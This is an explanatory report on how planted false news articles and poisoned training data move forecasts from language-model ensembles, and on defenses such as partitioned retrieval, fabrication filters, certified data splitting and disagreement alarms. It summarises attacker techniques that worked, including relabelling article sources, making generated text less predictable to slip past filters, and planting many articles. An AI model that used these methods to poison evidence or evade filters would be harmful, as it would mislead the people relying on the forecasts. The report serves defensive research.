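On stocks, the single search and the AIA Forecaster both have a reversal rate of 33%. Many stock forecasts are close to zero, and about 20% of those opposing the attacker changed direction even when a single search had missed the article. This ordinary variation accounts for most of the single search's reversals, while the attack caused most of the AIA Forecaster's. On politics and economic releases, the systems with more searches and more forecasts reversed far more often than the single search.

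Both larger systems were reconstructions that searched archives of 3,000 to 4,500 passages. On the open web, a false article would compete with far more genuine news, so the exposure rates could be quite different.

### How much averaging helps

The larger systems reduced the effect of an article they had read. Zhang and Stadie measured this by putting the article first in each agent's first search result. The first column of figures pools results from runs in which GLM-5.3 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash or GPT-5.6 made all the forecasts.

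| System | Reversal rate, three models | Reversal rate, Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Single search | 80% | 97% |
| AIA Forecaster | 54% | 96% |
| xAI's system | 60% | 93% |

Averaging accounted for only a small part of the reduction. The false article changed the decision (up, down or too small to act on) in 60% of cases for a single search, 39% for one AIA agent and 34% for the complete AIA system, which combines ten agents. Most of the drop came between the single search and the one agent. An agent reads about 22 passages instead of five, so the false one makes up a smaller share of its evidence. The supervisor rarely overrode the agents' average, even when it had identified the article as poorly sourced.

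Neither the extra reading nor the averaging helped much with Grok 4.20, which xAI uses in its own system. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the system determines how much of the evidence is false, and the model determines how much weight that evidence gets.

An average of eight separate forecasts can be easy to move, because the same false report can change nearly all of them. In one example from xAI's system, seven of the eight forecasts were for Disney's shares to rise over the next five days, and the average was a gain of 1.4%. The researchers then added a false report that Disney had been fined $2.5 billion. After the system found the report, seven of the eight forecasts were for a fall, and the average was a loss of 2.4%.

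### If all five members read the article

Suppose that the website's five models all put the chance of a rate cut below 0.5, that all of them read the false article, and that each moves above 0.5 independently with probability 0.74, the rate on prediction-market questions. The chance that at least three of them do so is

10(0.74)³(0.26)² + 5(0.74)⁴(0.26) + (0.74)⁵ = 0.274 + 0.390 + 0.222 = 0.886

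The median would reverse 89% of the time, more often than a single model, because the attack succeeds on each member more than half the time.

The five models would probably not be independent, since an article that convinces one is more likely to convince another. If they all reversed on exactly the same questions, the median would reverse 74% of the time. The lowest possible rate, and so the best case for the website, is 57%. It occurs when exactly two models reverse on some questions and all five reverse on the rest, for an average of 3.7 reversals per question.

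Luck matters even less when the published forecast is an average, because the average moves by exactly the mean change in its members' forecasts. If the article raises the five forecasts by 0.13 on average, the published forecast also rises by 0.13, however different the models are. Mixing model families reduces this change only if it brings in models that react less to the article.

The chance that the article reverses the median changes if some members never see the article. The table below gives this chance, still assuming each model that reads the article reverses its prediction with probability 0.74.

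| Chance that a member's search finds the article | All five find it or none do | Each finds it independently |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 15% | 2% |
| 90% | 80% | 79% |

The figures are rough because they leave out ordinary variation and combine rates from stock and prediction-market questions. Still, searching independently helps a lot when each search is narrow, but hardly at all when every member searches thoroughly. A website that improves each model's search to get better forecasts could lose most of the protection it had from separate searches.

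Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested what happens when only some members read a false passage. Each group consisted of three copies of one model, which answered questions about general knowledge, common sense and morality. If one copy had read the passage, the other two usually outvoted it. Letting the copies debate was never significantly better than voting in these groups, and it lowered accuracy on the moral questions by 7 to 12 percentage points because the misinformed copy sometimes persuaded the others. If two or three copies had read the passage, debate often did better than voting, by up to 24 points. Whoever runs the website would therefore need to know how many of its members had read the false story to tell whether a debate would help.

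### Why the average score can look normal

In the main stock test, the average barely changed because large losses where the article pointed the wrong way were offset by similar gains where it pointed the right way. Zhang and Stadie found the same pattern on the ForecastBench stock questions. Overall accuracy rose only from 55% to 56%, but accuracy fell from 51% to 27% where the article was wrong and rose from 59% to 88% where it was right.

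This cancellation depends on how often the attacker's article happens to be right. In the main stock test, it pointed the right way on 96 of the 183 questions. The forecaster's accuracy was 86% where the article was right and 15% where it was wrong. If the article had been right on only 15% of the questions, the forecaster's overall accuracy would have been about 26%, which the site's owners would surely notice.

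A trader who attacks a single question will hardly affect the site's average score. A rule that weights members by past accuracy would not reduce the weight of the members she misled until the question resolved, and not even then if the bank did cut its rate.

### Combinations of different families

Lu and Zhang, like Zhang and Stadie, ran each system on one model at a time, so neither study measured how far a false article moves a combination of different model families. No published forecasting experiment appears to have done so. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested such combinations for accuracy and calibration, comparing 1,121 pairs of language-model forecasters on ForecastBench questions. In 11 of 16 groups of forecasters, a pair of weaker models did at least as well as the strongest single model. The study did not test how such pairs respond to planted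 news.

The closest test of planted evidence comes from factual question answering. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models from different developers, Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2, read the same five passages and vote on the answers to 100 questions, and varied how many of the passages were false.

| False passages out of five | Questions on which the attacker's answer won |
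|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 99% |

The questions included which ocean the Titanic sank in, so the models probably knew many of the answers already. They still gave the attacker's answer almost every time when all five passages supported it. Mohanty and colleagues chose the three developers to make the models' errors as independent as possible. They conclude that different training does not produce independent errors when all the models read the same text.

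The test cannot isolate the effect of the vote, because the system also ranked the passages by how trustworthy they seemed and sometimes discarded genuine ones. In a separate test, the attacker knew how to avoid the system's first filter, and the panel and the other defenses together gave no measurable protection. The complete system gave the attacker's answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a single model with no defense. On a second set of questions, the rates were 85% and 86%.

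Genuine news can also mislead several models in the same direction. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, studied forecasts by four models, three from Google and one from OpenAI, on 111 prediction markets about Ukraine. When English-language news and comment made any of these models more confident that Russia would capture a place, the change was wrong 64% to 72% of the time, judged by later market prices. One model did no better even though its training data already covered the outcomes, which suggests that the problem lay mainly in the sources.

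However, the same planted material does not always mislead every model. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) placed false web pages in the search results of 13 models that were recommending products and services. Across all attacks, the success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The strongest attack succeeded 2% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini, 30% on Grok 4.3, 32% on DeepSeek V4 Pro and 50% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

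If these five models voted and failed independently, the attacker would win about 5% of the time. Even if their failures overlapped as much as possible, she would win at most 32% of the time, because she would need to fool nearly all of the three weaker models on each question. But this protection comes from two particular models rather than from having five developers. Replacing those two with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano raises the estimate for independent failures to about 20%. These estimates are rough because each success rate is based on only 44 questions.

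Product recommendations may be easier to defend than predictions because models have already learned something about the market. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) describes tests in which a web page promoted a nonexistent brand. Models were harder to fool in product categories where they agreed more about which real brands to recommend. Some of the resistant models noticed the fake brand, reasoned about it at length and rejected it. A model predicting a central bank's next decision has much less information to check a supposedly leaked memo against, because a real leak would also be new to it.

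## Giving each member separate data

None of the website's five models can check whether a leaked memo is real, but the website can control how many of them receive articles about it. If only one model receives a false article, the other four forecasts stay the same and the median hardly changes. Poisoned training data likewise has little effect on the median if only one model is trained on it.

### How many members the attacker must reach

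Suppose an odd number of members, n, each make a forecast, and each poisoned item can affect only one member. An attacker with m poisoned items can then change at most m forecasts, but can change them to any values. When the clean forecasts are sorted from lowest to highest, the median is in place h = (n + 1)/2. As long as m is smaller than h, the median after the attack must lie between the clean forecasts in places h − m and h + m.

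The median can end up above the clean forecast in place h + m only if at least h forecasts are above that value. Before the attack, at most n − h − m = h − 1 − m forecasts were above it, and the attacker can add at most m, so the total is at most h − 1, which is one too few. The same argument works for a fall.

For the five forecasts used earlier (0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25), the range is 0.15 to 0.20 if she reaches one model and 0.10 to 0.25 if she reaches two. If she reaches three, there is no limit.

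A trader who only wants the median to cross 0.5 may need to manipulate fewer models. If all five start below 0.5, she must push three above it. If one is already above, she needs two, and if two are, she needs only one. Separate data therefore give much less protection when the models are split around 0.5 than when they all start on the same side.

Separate data also helps when the models' forecasts are averaged. In Lu and Zhang's tests, a false article raised the forecast of the model that read it by 0.13 on average. If only one of the five models reads the article, an effect of that size raises the published average by less than 0.03.

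More generally, if each item can reach up to d of the n members, m items can reach up to md members. The median stays within the range of the clean forecasts as long as md is less than half of n. When every member uses the same source, d equals n, so one item can be enough to move the median outside that range.

### Training on separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020) built a training method on this principle in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The method divides the training examples into k parts, trains one classifier on each part, and lets the classifiers vote. To assign an example to a part, it turns the example into a number with a fixed rule called a hash function, divides that number by k, and uses the remainder. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as this number. Because the number depends only on the example itself, an attacker who inserts a poisoned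 image cannot move any other image to a different part.

Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, and so at most one vote. That vote can leave the winning class and go to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the result is certain to stay the same for any attack of up to

(v₁ − v₂) / 2

insertions or deletions, rounded down. (If the runner-up would win a tie, subtract one from the gap first.) This number is the prediction's certificate. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting one example and inserting another, which may fall into a different part.

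Suppose that 50 classifiers classify a picture, and 31 vote for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 7 for other classes. The gap is 19, so the certificate is 9. Nine poisoned images can at worst make the vote 22 to 21, and a tenth could make "dog" the winner. The certificate holds however cleverly the attacker designs her images, even if she knows the whole method. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so it is of little use if the original answer was wrong.

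The last column of the next table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct and certified answer.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
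| German traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |

No certificate can exceed k/2, so using more parts allows larger certificates, but it also leaves each classifier with fewer examples to learn from. For handwritten digits, which are easy to classify, the added protection outweighs the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 leaves each classifier with about 200 images, and both accuracy and protection get worse. Even with 50 parts, accuracy on normal images is only 70%, compared with about 93% for Pang and colleagues' three small networks, which were trained on the full dataset. In return, the 50-part method protects against nine changes to a training set of 50,000 images.

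Splitting the data reduces accuracy much less if the members can share some trustworthy data. Levine and Feizi also considered an attacker who can change labels but not images. Every classifier could then learn from all the unlabelled images, and only the labels had to be split. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89% accurate and tolerated 392 changed labels. This works only if the shared images are clean.

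Members can share some training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each part of the data to train several classifiers. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee only requires a limit on how many votes each example can affect.

### Splitting the data for language models

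Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied the method to a small language model, OLMo-2-1B. They took 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing the right software tool for a request, split them into 500 parts, and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to switch the vote to a tool of their choice. The maximum possible with 500 parts is 250, so nearly all the copies must have agreed on at least half of the requests.

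The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but need far more hardware.

Ghitu and Wicker also tested a real attack, which planted a chosen subject, such as Tesla, in a model's answers. They poisoned 10% of the preference data, which is used to train a model on which of two answers people prefer, and split the data into 20 parts. A split that size cannot certify protection against that much poison. Voting still reduced the attack's success rate in every case they tested, for example from 49% to 6% with OLMo and from 41% to 3% with a Qwen model. One likely reason is that the attack had worked less than half the time on a single model, and a majority vote suppresses a fault that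 appears in fewer than half of the members. Each copy also learned from only a fraction of the poisoned examples.

These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. All the copies in a combination start from the same pretrained model, so poison in the pretraining text would reach them all.

### What rival developers share

The website's five models come from different companies, but those companies can train on the same web pages, so one poisoned page can end up in the training data of all five.

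Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, also determined whether a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, so a developer that trains longer on clean data afterwards may end up with a less affected model.

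By a rough estimate, giving five developers separate data would force an attacker to plant three to five times as many documents to poison three of their models. Suppose that 250 documents are enough to poison any one model. If all five developers collect the same pages, the same 250 documents poison all five models. If a hash rule instead gave each page to only one developer, 250 documents would leave about 50 in each collection, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests. To poison three models, the attacker would then need about 750 documents if she could steer pages to particular developers, and about 1,250 if she could not. Even 1,250 web pages is a small number. Splitting the data into hundreds of parts would protect much better, but each part might then hold too little text to train a capable model.

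Using different models gives little protection if they are trained on the same poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), poisoned datasets generated by two teacher models influenced several different student models trained on them. The attack could survive defenses that inspect or filter the data, including some in which the defender knew exactly how the attack worked and what it was meant to promote.

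Evidence from public chatbots is less direct, because a chatbot may repeat a false claim from its training data or from a search. NewsGuard (2025), which rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time on average, up from 18% a year earlier. Euronews (2025) reports that the rates were 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 46% for Perplexity. These figures don't show how often several chatbots repeated the same false claim.

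NewsGuard tested chatbots from eleven companies on ten false claims and found that they repeated the claims more often in Mandarin than in English, where the rate was 24%. NewsGuard attributes the gap to the sources available in each language, since Chinese state media heavily influence Mandarin-language websites. Although the chatbots came from different developers, worse shared sources still raised the overall rate.

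Newer results are more encouraging. In a test with NewsGuard, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories from foreign states. Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026) reports that six chatbots answered 30 questions built on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. They debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in only 12 of 180 answers. But Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that chatbots were still citing such material in July.

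The trader has an advantage over a state propaganda campaign because her story is new, and nobody will have checked the leaked memo by the time the models read it. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed.

### Splitting the news

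The website can divide the news its models search, although it cannot divide their pretraining data. Zhang and Stadie tested a method called partitioned retrieval. It is based on RobustRAG, a 2024 defense that answers from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers. They used a hash to split their news archive into eight parts and ran one model eight times, letting it search a different part each time. The system reported the median of the eight forecasts.

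When every run read a false article, 82% of the opposing forecasts reversed. When the article was in only one run's share of the data, 14% did. This comparison makes the defense look as good as possible, because it assumes the undefended system always finds the article. When the systems ran their own searches on ForecastBench questions, the reversal rate fell only from 22% with a single search of the whole archive to 14% with partitioned retrieval.

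Splitting the archive also makes a false article easier to find, because each part contains only an eighth as much competing news. In one test, a single search of the whole archive found one planted article for about a quarter of the questions. With eight parts, on average just over one run per question read the article. The defense therefore replaces a moderate chance that most runs read the article with a high chance that one does.

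That average should not exceed one run if each article is in only one part. A likely explanation is that the archive stores passages of about 220 words and the hash assigns each passage separately, so a 400-word article could be split between two parts. Assigning whole articles, or everything from one publisher, to the same part would prevent this.

### More articles, and a filter

An attacker who knows about the eight parts can publish more than one article. Zhang and Stadie wrote four versions of each invented event, framed as stories about earnings, a competitor, a price movement or the wider economy. The reversal rate under partitioned retrieval rose from 15% to 38%. Eight ordinary runs that all searched the whole archive did no worse, with a rate of 33%.

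The researchers also tested a filter: the forecasting model first read each passage alone and removed it if it seemed fabricated. On its own, the filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles and cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%. But it removed only 35% of genuine articles in which the researchers had changed one fact. These distorted articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter. They are less persuasive than invented articles because they have to keep the rest of a real story.

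The two defenses have different weaknesses, so Zhang and Stadie combined them by filtering the passages inside each of the eight parts. Rerunning the undefended eight-run system with no attack reverses about 9% of forecasts, which is the baseline for these rates.

| Articles in the archive | Reversal rate, eight parts | Reversal rate, eight parts and filter | Runs with a false article after filtering |
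|---|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 4 invented, framed differently | 38% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 1 distorted | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| 4 distorted | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| 8 distorted | 18% | 14% | 23% |
| 16 distorted | 26% | 18% | 38% |

The combined defense stopped both kinds of attack when the attacker used four articles. The filter caught nearly all the invented articles, and the distorted articles that passed it reached too few runs to control the median. With sixteen distorted articles, on 38% of questions a false article got past the filter in more than half of the runs, and the reversal rate rose to twice its ordinary level. The sixteen-article result is based on only 42 questions, so the exact rate is uncertain. The attacker also didn't tune her articles to pass the filter, as a determined attacker would.

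### One forecast for each article

Lu and Zhang tested a version called isolate-then-aggregate, which divides the evidence after the search instead of before it. The system searches the whole archive, makes one forecast from each article it keeps and one without any article, and takes the median.

| False articles | Reversal rate, no defense | Reversal rate, isolate-then-aggregate | Average rise in probability with the defense |
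|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 18% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 74% | 52% | 0.13 |

The defense's ordinary variation was 12% to 13%, so it removed most of the effect of a single article. It failed against five articles because the system made only about seven forecasts per question. As the bound implies, the attacker controls the median if four of those forecasts rest on false articles. Partitioned retrieval fixes the number of runs in advance, but in this system false articles compete with genuine news for the same few places, and the relevance filter favours the attacker's articles.

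Without an attack, isolating the articles improved the forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. The small models tend to give higher probabilities after reading more articles, and this bias disappears when each forecast uses only one. A forecaster without this bias might do worse with isolated articles, because no single forecast could combine clues from two of them.

The researchers also tried to keep false articles out. Accepting articles only from the 2,000 most frequent publishers blocked unknown websites without reducing accuracy, but the attack regained its full effect, with a 77% reversal rate, once the researchers relabelled the same articles with names from the list. A filter that rejected unusually predictable text, which is typical of language models, removed every false article and 5% of genuine ones. But when the researchers made the writing model choose its words more randomly,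 most of its articles passed the filter and 67% of opposing forecasts reversed.

### What the protection costs

Zhang and Stadie measured how often each defense changed a decision when there was no attack.

| Defense | Decisions changed | Changed by running the undefended system again | Genuine passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 27% | 18% | 34% |
| Eight parts | 21% to 25% | 9% | none |
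| Both | 29% | 9% | 39% |

Neither defense made the forecasts measurably less accurate, though the test could not have detected a loss of a few percentage points. The defenses more clearly made the forecasts cautious. With both on, the share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. The filter discarded 47% of fresh genuine articles. Splitting the archive reduced the response to a fresh genuine article by about a third, because the median also discounts a true story that only one run finds.

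Each forecast with both defenses took 48 model calls (40 to judge passages and 8 to forecast) instead of one. A website that publishes a few hundred forecasts a week may be able to afford this.

Control of the search index is a harder requirement, because a system that searches the open web cannot divide the index as the owner of a news archive can. Neither of the two leading systems that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt could use partitioned retrieval as designed, although they were the most likely to find the false article. They could use the filter, but the distorted articles bypass it. Zhang and Stadie suggest limiting each agent to different sources instead, but they did not test this.

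### Do different architectures still help?

The bound does not depend on architecture, so five copies of one model, each with its own archive, get the same guarantee as five models from different companies. All the defense results above come from combinations that each used a single model.

Variety can reduce a certificate, because when members disagree, the gap in votes between the winner and the runner-up is smaller. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates came close to the maximum because their 500 very similar copies nearly always agreed. But Levine and Feizi found that giving each classifier a different random seed made the vote more accurate, because the members' errors were less alike. Their guarantee would also have held if they had used a different architecture for each part, as long as they fixed the choice in advance.

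Using models from different families could help most when the attacker reaches only just enough members to reverse the median. Suppose that all five models start below 0.5, three of them read a false article, and each of those three reverses with probability 0.74, the rate on prediction-market questions. The median then reverses only if all three do, which happens 74% of the time if they always react alike and 0.74³, or 41%, of the time if they react independently. When all five models read the article, independence instead raises the median's reversal rate from 74% to 89%. Separate sources would therefore make varied reactions useful, but nobody has measured how independently models from different families react to the same false story. Zhang and Stadie's eight parts would allow a direct test comparing eight runs of one model with eight different models.

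Giving each member separate news also does not protect against an altered file that every member receives, or against poisoned pretraining data when all the members share a base model. Using different architectures may still help with the altered file, and using different base models may help with the poisoned data if their training data do not overlap too much.

Buying a second news archive would give the website only limited protection. With five models and two archives, one archive must serve at least three models, and an article planted there could control the median. With three archives serving two, two and one models, an article planted in one archive could reach at most two models. The archives would need to carry different stories, however, and commercial news indexes often carry the same press releases and syndicated stories. The fake polls of August 2026 spread through several established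 news organisations. If two of the three archives carry the same false story, it reaches at least three of the five models.

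## Using disagreement between members as a warning

When a false story reaches only one or two of the website's five models, their forecasts may differ widely, and the site can treat the difference as a warning. In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) borrow this idea from a 1977 software method in which programmers independently write several programs to the same specification and the system compares their results as they run. Flight-control software on modern airliners uses this method.

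### Rules for raising an alarm

Under the strictest rule, unanimity, the combination answers only if all its members agree, and otherwise rejects the input. Jonas and Evans (2020) define this rule for classifiers in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*. They tested it on handwritten digits, with each member trained to resist attacks on particular digits. The last column of the table gives the share of images for which they could prove that no small alteration would make all the members agree on a wrong digit.

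| Members | Wrong answers, no attack | Rejected, no attack | Provably safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | none | 72.7% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 5.0% | 74.7% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 8.1% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.7% | 85.4% |

Each added member creates another chance for harmless disagreement, so rejections rise. For harder tasks, Jonas and Evans suggest tolerating a few dissenters or treating related answers as the same.

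Five probabilities will almost never match exactly, so the website would need a tolerance, such as flagging any member more than 0.25 from the median. If the clean forecasts are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25, and the trader pushes one of them to 0.99, this rule flags that member. The rule works badly when an attack affects every member. In the earlier example where the published average rose from 0.39 to 0.61, the five forecasts after the attack were 0.35, 0.58, 0.66, 0.71 and 0.75. The rule flags only the 0.35, which comes from the member that the attack moved least. Dropping it would raise the average to 0.68.

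Lu and Zhang recommend widening the stated uncertainty when members disagree, instead of committing to a median. The site could do this by publishing a range beside its figure. Moving the figure itself towards 0.5 would be a mistake. If the site moved its figure halfway to 0.5 whenever members disagreed, one member answering 0.99 would raise the published figure from 0.20 to 0.35, about as much as the trader could gain by attacking a plain average.

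The site could also abstain. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a gradual form of abstention for systems that generate text from k models, of which s are assumed to be safe. The system draws an answer from a random model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that answer) / (average of all k)

If the system has accepted nothing after R tries, it abstains. Suppose two tampered models out of five give an answer a probability of 0.9, while the other three give it 0.01. With s = 3, the system accepts that answer only 2.7% of the times it is drawn. It always accepts a drawn answer if all five models give it the same probability. Allowing more tries reduces abstentions but increases risk. When the tries run out, a variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) chooses at random between abstaining and returning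 one of the better-supported answers it had rejected.

### Which attacks split the members

An adversarial example built on one model family often fails on others, so the models usually disagree about it. But an attacker who knows two families can build one image to fool both, as Mahmood and colleagues did. A disagreement alarm would miss any such image that both models gave the same wrong label.

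It is harder to predict whether disagreement would reveal planted evidence. Suppose all five models start below 0.5 and read the false article, and each has a 0.74 probability of moving above 0.5, as the trader wants. They would end up split 78% of the time if they reacted independently, but never if they always reacted alike. Genuine surprising news could also split them, so a split would not show whether the article was false.

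A false article can even end an existing disagreement. Zhang and Stadie found that prediction-market forecasts already on the attacker's side stayed there 95% of the time. If two of the five models start on the attacker's side and three against, and they react independently, all five end up on the attacker's side 37% of the time. In those cases, a unanimity rule would no longer flag a question that it would have flagged before the attack.

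Even without an attacker, agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) sampled eight answers to each medical question from one language model. Of the unanimous answers, 13.4% were wrong on a standard set of questions and 79% were wrong on expert-level questions. Answers from five different models should share fewer mistakes than eight answers from one model.

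The same study tested unanimous answers by searching for evidence against them and asking the model again. Wrong answers changed 14% to 26.5% of the time and correct ones 3.3% to 5.5%, so most wrong answers did not change. The researchers combined this test with a check on whether the eight written justifications supported one another. Their system could then answer 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9%, and left the rest to a clinician. For a leaked memo, the search might find a denial from the central bank, but probably not in the first few hours.

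### Detection experiments

The best results with members from different developers come from speech recognition. Zeng and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, and compared its transcripts with those of a newer DeepSpeech version, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. In one altered recording, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't". DeepSpeech transcribed this as "a sight for sore eyes", while the Google and Amazon systems transcribed it correctly. A detector based on these comparisons missed 0.21% of 2,400 altered recordings and raised false alarms on 0.04% of 2,400 normal ones, or about one recording. The method needs accurate members. Accuracy fell below 80% when the detector compared DeepSpeech only with Kaldi, which made many mistakes on normal speech.

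No attack at the time could fool several of these recognisers at once, so the researchers simulated some by giving the detector the similarity scores that such attacks would produce. A detector trained only on ordinary attacks still caught 99.8% of simulated attacks that fooled two of the four systems, but only 30% to 65% of those that fooled three. Training on these stronger simulated attacks reduced misses to 2.1%, with false alarms on 3.5% of normal recordings. The method still needs at least one recogniser that the attack doesn't fool, which is no longer a safe assumption. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used varied surrogates to fool four online services and 16 open-source recognisers every time, without querying any of them (*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*).

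Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, did the same with images. They gave the outputs of two convolutional networks of different design, VGG16 and ResNet50, to a separate classifier that judged whether the image was an attack. It caught 91% to 97% of four kinds of gradient attack on CIFAR-10. Its overall accuracy implies false alarms on roughly 7% to 11% of normal images. The conditions favoured the defender. Each attack targeted only one of the two networks and stopped as soon as that network made a mistake, and attacks that barely fool one network seldom fool another.

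Detectors that rely on disagreement have done much worse against attackers who know about them and adapt. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposes comparing one model's answers on different versions of an image, such as the original, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. The detector was 99.74% accurate against attackers who were unaware of it. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues defeated the detector with small changes to images, by searching for changes that produced the same wrong answer in all three versions. They also combined three unrelated detectors and found that evading all of them took hardly more distortion than evading the strongest one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports similar failures for ten detection methods. One of them, which looked at a network's inner layers, caught only 81% of attacks, with 28% false alarms,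 even when the attacks weren't designed to evade it.

### How many alarms are real

Attacks are presumably rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose attackers target 1% of the website's questions, and the alarm goes off on 90% of those and on 20% of the others. Out of 10,000 questions, 100 are under attack and 90 of them set off the alarm, but 1,980 of the 9,900 normal questions also set it off. Only 90 of the 2,070 alarms, or about 4%, are real.

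In general, if attackers target a share π of the questions, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The next table applies this to measured rates, still assuming that 1% of inputs are attacks. Zhang and Stadie's rates are for models judging whether single news passages were fabricated.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
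|---|---|---|---|
| Language models judging news passages (Zhang and Stadie) | 98% | 46% | 2% |
| Inner layers of an image classifier | 81% | 28% | 3% |
| Two image classifiers (Monteiro and colleagues), weakest case | 91% | about 9% | about 9% |
| Four speech recognisers (Zeng and colleagues) | 99.8% | 0.04% | 96% |

The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. With 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half the alarms to be real. Speech recognisers can achieve this because a clear recording has one correct transcript. Forecasting models have no common answer to agree on, and capable ones often disagree about an uncertain event for good reasons.

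With the rates in the first example, a person who checked every alarm would look at 23 questions for each attack found. That might be acceptable for a website with a few hundred questions a week. If the website instead gave no forecast whenever there was an alarm, it would lose about a fifth of its forecasts.

### Doubt that does not change the forecast

A warning also has to affect the published forecast. In 29% of Zhang and Stadie's attacked runs, the AIA Forecaster's supervisor wrote in its reasoning that the event was supported by only a single wire report or was missing from other coverage. But it was confident enough to override the agents' average in only 10 of 300 runs. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor overrode the average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the false article.

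Zhang and Stadie suggest a fixed rule that discounts any event with only one source. An attacker could respond by publishing several articles, so Zhang and Stadie also suggest requiring independent sources and counting near-copies as one. Many true stories start with a single report, and nobody has measured how much genuine news these rules would discard.

The researchers also tried to make forecasts uncertain by planting two false articles that pointed in opposite directions, but this made the forecasts larger. On 41 stock questions, the typical forecast from single forecasters that read both articles was 1.9 times as large as without an attack, and the share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% to 31%. The forecast followed the attacker's main article 44% of the time, compared with 86% when that article appeared alone. Although 83% of the models' written explanations mentioned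 the conflict, none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction.

A model's own confidence is therefore a poor warning, but comparing several models might work better against this attack. Swapping the order of the two articles sometimes changed which one the model followed, so members that read them in different orders could disagree. The agents inside the AIA Forecaster did pick different sides, and their forecasts partly cancelled out. The final forecasts were still bolder than without an attack, and the share too small to act on fell from 76% to 61%.

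### The cost of abstaining

Some attackers only want to leave the website without a usable forecast, perhaps because its figure was about to move against them. A strict alarm makes this easy. Suppose all five members would answer a yes-or-no question correctly on the original input, but an altered input fools each one independently 30% of the time.

| The site answers if | Wrong answer | No answer | Right answer |
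|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 0.2% | 83% | 17% |
| At least four agree | 3% | 44% | 53% |
| At least three agree | 16% | 0% | 84% |

Requiring all members to agree almost rules out a wrong answer, but the attacker can make the site abstain by fooling any one member. Jonas and Evans's proofs don't rule out this attack, because they guarantee only that the members will not all agree on a wrong digit. The site also has to decide what to show readers when it abstains. If it leaves yesterday's figure up, the trader can keep a number she likes on the site by causing a disagreement.

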